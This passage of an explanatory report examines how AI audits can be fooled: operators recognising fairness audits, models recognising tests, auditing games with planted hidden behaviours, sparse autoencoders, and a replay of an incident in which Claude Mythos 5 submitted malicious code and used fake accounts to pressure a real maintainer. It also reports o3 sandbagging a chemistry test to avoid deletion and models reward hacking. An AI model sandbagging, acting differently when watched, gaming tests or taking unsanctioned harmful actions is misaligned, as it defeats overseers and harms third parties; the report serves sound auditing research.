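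The 85.8% figure does not describe easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had failed it in four tries. They also preferred questions where a failure would look absurd. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so an office that gives its model typed text may see fewer errors than one that uses scanned forms. The comparison between one try and many is more informative than the absolute scores.

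Repeating a question with new random seeds reveals only part of this fault. The rest appears only when testers change the question, as with the decision models whose answers changed with the order of the options. A purchase contract could require a system to pass the same case several times in several forms, though testers can still miss a variation that matters.

### Audits that an operator can recognise

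All these tests rely on the operator treating a test case like a real one. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) lists ways a dishonest operator might mislead an auditor. The operator could answer the auditor's queries differently from ordinary ones, present a biased sample of its decisions, or attach fair-looking explanations to unfair decisions.

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) describes a typical black-box audit as a simple game. The auditor sends a set of cases, compares how often two groups get a favourable answer, and passes the operator if the difference is within a fixed tolerance. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves that an auditor with only one interface to query cannot detect any manipulation that keeps the result within the tolerance, provided the operator knows the queries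 and what the auditor is measuring.

If an honest operator can pass an audit that only queries the system through its interface, a dishonest operator could pass by returning the same answers, and the auditor would have nothing to compare them with. The audit therefore shows how the interface behaves but not how the operator treats real people. A second auditor who repeats the same queries would get the same result, which might make a false pass more convincing.

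The proof does not show that operators usually cheat, and it depends on the operator recognising the audit. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) makes a similar assumption and notes that manipulation is easier when the operator receives all the queries before answering any. Unannounced queries from ordinary accounts, spread over several months, would make the audit harder to recognise. This is another reason to protect testers from account suspensions.

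A second source of answers helps even when the operator recognises the audit. Suppose an advice charity collects 200 refusal letters and sends the same files to the audit interface, which approves 60 of them. If the system normally changes its answer on about 5% of refused files, the charity would expect about 10 approvals. The other 50 need an explanation, although the cause could be an innocent update to the model. To avoid such contradictions, an operator has to give the auditor the same decisions it gave the claimants, and those would reveal any bias. The letters need not be a perfect sample, but the comparison could still miss manipulations too small to distinguish from ordinary errors and variation.

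Auditors can also use what they know about the task. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, the auditor starts with a set of models that an operator could plausibly use. If the system's answers fit none of these models, for instance because work history has no effect on an unemployment claim, the auditor has reason to doubt the operator's honesty. The 2023 proof limits this defence too, because an operator can make manipulated answers consistent with one another.

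An operator could also be honest during the audit and change the model afterwards. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) considers an operator that shows auditors a fair model, then switches to one that is more accurate but may be unfair. Auditors who know what type of model the operator uses may need fewer queries to limit such switching. The cryptographic commitments and attested hardware described earlier address the switch more directly because they can link each real decision to the model the auditor tested.

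Having several auditors may not help if one is dishonest. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* studies an operator that colludes with one auditor, who can distort the combined result when the auditors pool their measurements. Publishing each auditor's results separately would at least let readers see which one disagreed.

Querying a system may not reveal some faults, even when the operator is honest. Theorists have proved that someone who controls a model's training can plant certain behaviour that no practical amount of querying will find.

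### Models that recognise a test

With some frontier models, the operator need not do anything for tests and real use to differ. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use, and possibly to act differently in each. Researchers measure it in several ways:

- They ask the model whether a conversation is a test and compare its answer with the truth.
- They count how often the model mentions being tested, either in its answer or in its written reasoning.
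- They edit the written reasoning to add or remove thoughts about being tested, then see whether the model's behaviour changes.
- They look for signs of recognition in the model's internal activations.

O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* gives results from the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) reports results for OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

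| Model | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Tests it correctly identified | 80%, up from 72% for its predecessor |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Interactions in which it disclosed that it knew | 2.3%, down from 11% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Recognition stated in its reasoning | 0.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Recognition found only in its activations | 6.5% |
| o3 | Covert actions after researchers removed reasoning about tests | Up from 13.2% to 24.2% |
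| o3 | Covert actions after researchers added such reasoning | Down from 24.5% to 18.6% |

The results for Opus 4.6 suggest that reading what a model writes is becoming a less reliable way to tell whether it has recognised a test. But a model may recognise a test when asked and never consider the question otherwise, so an 80% identification rate does not mean that it behaves differently in 80% of tests. The rate also means little without knowing how often the model mistakes real conversations for tests, since a model that always answered "test" would identify every test.

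The o3 experiments are stronger evidence that recognising a test affects a model's behaviour, because the researchers changed the model's reasoning and its behaviour changed too. In both comparisons, the model took more covert actions when its reasoning did not mention a test. However, the experiments tested for scheming, so they do not show whether evaluation awareness would affect a model's accuracy on benefit claims.

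A model may also deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. O'Brien describes a 2025 experiment in which o3 took a chemistry test with a hidden note saying high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers, then deliberately failed the test, although nobody had told it to protect itself. Repeating that test would underestimate the model's knowledge of chemistry every time.

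Testing can still work fairly well against a model that recognises most tests, but not against one that recognises nearly all of them. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test but misbehaves in 1% of all other cases. If it recognises 80% of 3,000 tests, the other 600 will almost certainly expose the fault. If it recognises 99%, only 30 are left, and there is about a 74% chance that none of them will expose the fault. The testers would then report an upper bound of 0.1% on the rate of misbehaviour, while the system misbehaved in 100,000 of ten million real decisions.

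Apollo Research argues that evaluators should assume evaluation awareness is always present and affects every black-box test. It wants evaluators to have access to the model's full written reasoning, its activations, versions with fewer safeguards, and any tools the developer uses to suppress the model's awareness of tests. Apollo's business is testing models, so it would benefit from this access. Its assumption goes further than the o3 results support, but the researchers in those experiments did have to edit the model's reasoning, which shows why evaluators of scheming need more than queries.

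O'Brien also recommends keeping models' reasoning readable and monitoring them more closely after release. Monitoring avoids part of the problem because it uses real cases, but it finds harm only after somebody has suffered it. A benefits office can also make its tests harder to recognise by taking the full text of old claims, changing the names and dates, and sending them through the same system as new claims. Invented files are often suspiciously tidy, without the missing pages, spelling mistakes and irrelevant letters found in real ones.

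## Re-running a system compared with looking inside it

A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test may still show evidence of this in its internal activations. To see whether auditors can find such evidence, researchers run "auditing games", in which they plant a hidden behaviour in a model and challenge people who don't know what it is to discover it. The organisers know the right answer, so they can compare methods in a way that an audit of a commercial system rarely allows.

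### Contests to find a hidden objective

*AI Deception* (2025), a survey of research on deceptive models, describes three ways auditors can look for a hidden objective. They can search the training data for the source of a suspicious behaviour, try to draw the behaviour out in conversation, or examine the model's weights and activations.

Samuel Marks and colleagues held one such contest for *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model to conceal its objective of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training signal without doing what the developer wanted. Three of four teams of human auditors discovered the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

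Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate. Three successes out of four are compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 99%. The total is also weak evidence of which method works best, because a team with several tools can find a clue with one and confirm it with another. Nobody can repeat the contest with the same people once they know the answer.

Trenton Bricken and colleagues therefore gave the same challenge to an AI agent, which can start afresh each time. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that could chat with the model, analyse data and use tools that read the model's internals. In one example, an internal clue led the agent to suspect that a model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by testing the model's answers.

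The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) used a contest to compare ten methods of detecting sandbagging, or deliberate failure on tests, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*. Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access, which shows only a model's behaviour, was insufficient to identify the sandbagging models.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

For AuditBench, a much larger contest, Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to each have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety, or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

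The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned from 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents about tests in which the model had behaved that way. They then trained every model not to confess, using either a milder method that showed it discreet replies or a stricter one that also penalised confessions. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of secrecy training make 56 models.

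The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target and set the target's system prompt, and it usually had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each attempt, and it succeeded if another model judged that any of them described the planted behaviour. It made 16 attempts per model with each tool, or 896 attempts per tool.

| Extra tool | Type | Success rate |
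|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with help | Black-box | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with help | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with help | Black-box | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, without help | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from an automated tester | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The three best tools change how the model receives text. In text completion, the model continues raw text outside any conversation. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of its own. In prefilling, the agent chooses the first words of the model's answer. The "help" was a second model that wrote many varied prompts. Without this help, the agent often neglected the tools, and in two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never used it.

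These results favour black-box methods, but an outsider may not be able to use the best ones, because a commercial chat service may not let customers write the start of an answer or remove the conversation format. The 35.5% for ordinary chat is therefore closer to what a claimant's adviser could achieve. Even a successful audit produced ten suspicions, most of them presumably wrong, and someone would have to check them all.

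The white-box tools worked much better on some models than on others. The next table shows the average change in success rate when the agent had one of the five white-box tools.

| Source of the behaviour | Training against confessing | Change from ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | Up 6.7 points, from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Milder | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stricter | Down 3.5 points |
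| Conversations | Stricter | Down 3.8 points |

Text completion with help found the behaviour in more than 80% of attempts on the models trained on documents, probably because those models tend to continue raw text with something like their training documents. On the hardest group, which learned from conversations and had the stricter training, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

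Nobody knows which group most resembles a frontier model that picked up a fault by accident. Planting a behaviour with brief extra training changes a small part of the model, and such changes may be easier to find than a fault that developed gradually. On the other hand, a stronger auditor than Haiku 4.5 might make better use of the internal tools. The contest is good evidence that white-box access did not automatically help in early 2026, but it doesn't show how much it could eventually help.

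Auditors may do better if they also have the model from before the suspect training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Julian Minder and colleagues in which an agent compared a model's activations before and after the extra training. The agent identified the subject of that training significantly more accurately than methods that only prompted the model. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes two other comparisons, one that isolates the main change in the weights and one that exaggerates differences in the models' output scores. An office that rents a commercial model probably cannot supply the earlier version.

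### How a sparse autoencoder works

One of the white-box tools in AuditBench was the sparse autoencoder, which is meant to make a model's activations readable. At each token, every layer of Llama 3.3 70B produces 8,192 numbers, which are its activations. A single number rarely has a clear meaning because the model spreads each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder rewrites these numbers as a sum of a few recurring patterns, called features.

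1. Researchers run a large amount of text through the model and record the activations at one layer.
2. They train a separate network to turn each list of activations, a, into a list of feature strengths, f, and then to rebuild the original list from those strengths:

   f = max(0, W₁a + b₁)

   â = W₂f + b₂

3. The training adjusts W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ to make this quantity as small as possible:

   loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ × Σ fᵢ

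The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt list, â, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. For each feature, the researchers collect the passages in which it is strongest, and a person or a language model reads them and writes a label, such as "criticism of government". To test the label, the researchers strengthen or weaken the feature while the model runs and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the label predicts.

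A toy example shows what the penalty does. Suppose an activation has two numbers, (1.2, 1.6), and there are three features: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two features, with strengths of 1.2 and 1.6, rebuild the activation exactly. So does the third feature alone, with a strength of 2. The penalty is 2.8λ for the pair and 2λ for the single feature, so training favours the single feature. People will find one feature easier to label than two, but the calculation does not prove that the model uses the pattern as one concept.

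AuditBench recorded a model's activations on 50 general prompts and used an autoencoder to list the 50 strongest features at each token. Another model discarded the tokens whose features had no common theme. The autoencoder helped most with a model trained to criticise AI regulation when users discussed specific laws. In one version of that model, an auditing agent found the behaviour in one of 16 attempts with ordinary chat and in eight of 16 with the autoencoder. Features about regulation and criticism of government prompted the agent to ask about AI policy.

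The researchers chose this example because the tool made a clear difference, but across the whole contest sparse autoencoders helped little on any group of models. Even in this case, two of the black-box tools succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The autoencoder revealed features about the format of programming contests, a strong hint, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour.

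### Internal signs that a model recognises a test

Internal tools have a clearer advantage when the fault is that a model treats tests differently. A simple method starts with pairs of similar prompts, one that looks like a test and one that looks like real use. Researchers average the activations for each kind and subtract one average from the other:

v = average activation for tests − average activation for real use

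They can then score a new activation by how far it points in the direction v. The score can rise even if the model doesn't mention the test. According to Apollo Research, Anthropic got the figure given earlier for unstated recognition in Claude Mythos Preview by using probes built from contrasting prompts, along with a tool that puts activations into words.

Researchers with access to a model's internals can weaken its internal signal that it is being tested by subtracting part of the corresponding vector from its activations as it runs. According to Apollo Research, some forms of misbehaviour increased when Anthropic suppressed signals of this kind in Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. An outsider with only black-box access can make a test more realistic, but can't run the same test with the signal weakened.

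The result still needs checking. If the test prompts were tidier than the real ones, v would partly represent tidiness. Subtracting anything from a model's activations may also disrupt it in ways unrelated to tests. Researchers can check for this by subtracting random directions of the same size. If those cause as much misbehaviour, the original result provides little evidence about test recognition.

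### Replaying an incident with more facts

Re-runs can also reveal a lot about what influences a model if testers change what it knows. In July 2026, during a UK AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real, unrelated software project. It submitted malicious code, then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine of 43 runs in which the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

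*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the model attacked its targets because it lacked evidence that they were real. The model had called them "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise.

Their method relied on a feature of long tasks. When the record of a model's work becomes too long, the software replaces it with a summary and the model continues from there. The researchers produced a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They added clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then did one of two things:

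- They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while a simulator without internet access invented the responses of websites and software.
- They asked the model directly about the situation, for example whether the attack would harm a real person.

They added 0 to 16 clarifications, in steps of two, and did 25 runs at each number. They chose random sets of clarifications instead of changing one fact at a time.

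With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack was outside the permitted scope and would harm someone. But even with all 16, it kept attacking in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only three of 25 runs.

Järviniemi and colleagues find it concerning that the model sometimes ignored such a plain instruction. But the instruction stopped the attack in the other 22 runs, which none of the facts had done. The experiment therefore rules out the simplest excuse, that Mythos 5 attacked only because nothing had told it that the maintainer was real. It also suggests that explicit prohibitions influence this model much more than facts from which it should infer that an action is wrong. The researchers reached both conclusions without examining any activations.

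Twenty-five runs are too few to rule out a small effect. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, the 16 clarifications might still stop the attack in up to 11% of cases. For models that attacked less consistently, the random sets show how the amount of information affected them, but not which fact mattered. Changing one fact at a time, as the Rotterdam reporters did, could have identified that fact.

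In every experiment, the researchers also started from an edited version of the original summary, with misleading words such as "persona" and "sim" replaced by neutral ones. The replay therefore doesn't show how much the misleading words contributed to the original attack.

### What the replay left unexplained

The results show that Mythos 5 continued despite the evidence, but they don't establish why. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, the model often gave poor reasons for thinking otherwise. For example, it cited a file in the project containing instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable.

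Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching conclusions that let them finish a task. They lacked the information about training needed to test this. They also acknowledge that the written reasoning and the answers both come from the model under investigation, so it is unclear how anyone could verify them.

At least three explanations fit the evidence. The model may have represented the maintainer as simulated while it worked, and as real only when someone asked. It may have represented the maintainer as real all along and attacked anyway. Or whether the maintainer was real may have played no part in its work until someone raised the question. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack included explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems, so the third explanation is plausible for many of those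 runs.

An internal test could help separate these explanations. Researchers could look for a signal that distinguishes real people from fictional ones, measure it just before the attack, then strengthen it and see whether the model stops. They would first have to show that the signal works in other situations, and AuditBench suggests this might be difficult.

The apparent gap between the models' answers and their actions also depended on the question. Six of seven models often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that attacking would harm a real person. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models. An auditor who asks a model for its reasons should therefore ask in several ways.

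The researchers then tested eight models in 100 new simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and none for Claude Opus 5.5. The newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test. The improvement might be real, or the newer models might just be better at recognising such tests. Running the scenarios again will not show which explanation is right, but weakening the internal signals of recognition might, if the method proves reliable.

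### Where internal explanations fail

Finding no suspicious feature with a sparse autoencoder is weak evidence that a model has no fault, because the autoencoder shows only the part of the activations that it can reconstruct. The AuditBench tool also examined just one layer and 50 prompts, so it might have missed a behaviour that appears only in rare conversations.

A convincing label can also be wrong. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Jing Huang and colleagues tested labels that GPT-4 had written for individual neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. The labels described some of the text that made a neuron active, but even the most confident ones had high error rates. When the researchers altered the neurons, they found little or no evidence in the model's behaviour that the neurons played the role the labels gave them.

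The results of looking inside a model can depend on arbitrary choices by the analyst. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the same model with the same data, changing only the random seed. In one large autoencoder for a Llama model, only about 30% of the features also appeared with a different seed. An auditor might therefore find a "foreign surname" feature that a colleague using another seed does not. The feature could still be real, since the two autoencoders may have divided the same information differently, but a regulator should not rely on it until someone has tested its effect on the system's decisions.

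Altering a model can also create false evidence. In AuditBench, models steered towards honesty often generated false confessions, and the agent wasted effort on them. This is the main reason honesty steering did much worse than ordinary chat.

### The case against relying on internals

Neel Nanda, who leads research on mechanistic interpretability at Google DeepMind, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that people should not expect his own field to prove a model safe. Internal methods make errors and miss things, so they cannot give high confidence that deception is absent. He thinks black-box methods also have serious weaknesses, because a capable model could fake good behaviour. He recommends using both as layers of defence that fail in different ways. Earlier that year, his team had cut back its work on sparse autoencoders after a much simpler internal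 method did better at detecting harmful requests.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that large models are complex systems, like brains or the weather, and that nobody should expect to reduce them to a few mechanisms a person can follow. They point out that years of effort have produced little of practical use. They would rather study patterns across many neurons, such as those associated with honesty, and learn to control them.

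Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument is strong against the hope of a complete explanation but weaker against more limited uses, because an auditor who wants to know whether a surname affected a refusal only needs to trace one influence. In the bottled water example, the agent could work out what to test from an incomplete internal clue. Their alternative also requires access to activations, so their essay does not support relying on outside reproduction alone.

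Supporters of interpretability had set a more ambitious goal. In April 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei hoped that interpretability could reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. The AuditBench results, published in February 2026, fell far short of that. They fit Nanda's position better, since internal tools helped the auditor with some models and misled it with others.

### Repeating an internal finding

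An internal finding is a measurement that other people need to be able to repeat. Suppose an internal alarm detects 90% of deceptive models and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones, and that 20 of every 1,000 models are deceptive. It will flag 18 deceptive models and 98 honest ones, so about 16% of its flags will be correct. If a second team tests the flagged models with an equally accurate method whose errors are independent, both methods will flag about 16 deceptive models and 10 honest ones, so about 62% of the models flagged twice will be deceptive. If the second team just re-runs the first team's software, it will repeat the same false alarms.

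The kinds of reproduction that apply to decisions also apply here. Re-running the same autoencoder on the same weights and prompts confirms that the analyst reported its output honestly. Training a new one with a different seed shows whether the feature depends on chance. External validation requires some models with faults the organisers know about and some with none. AuditBench provides models with known faults that anyone can download, but all 56 have a planted behaviour, so its success rates do not show how often an auditor would report a fault in a sound model.

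Outsiders have much less chance to repeat findings about closed models. In the Mythos 5 investigation, only a few researchers at UK AISI and Anthropic could analyse the unredacted transcripts. Anthropic did its own assessment, and UK AISI is giving METR the transcripts and relevant access for an independent review. METR could use that review to test the "motivated reasoning" explanation, particularly if it can also run new experiments on the model.

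Courts may have to decide how much weight to give such evidence. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes that US courts defer to government agencies that have audited their AI tools to set standards. Caputo thinks agencies could begin with existing kinds of evaluation, and considers verification through interpretability more speculative.

Suppose a benefits office tells a tribunal that a probe of its AI system's internals found no sign that the claimant's surname influenced the refusal. The tribunal could ask a second expert to build a separate probe, but it should also ask for the system to be re-run many times on the same application with only the surname changed. If the system then refuses clearly less often, the surname affects its decisions, whatever the probe found.
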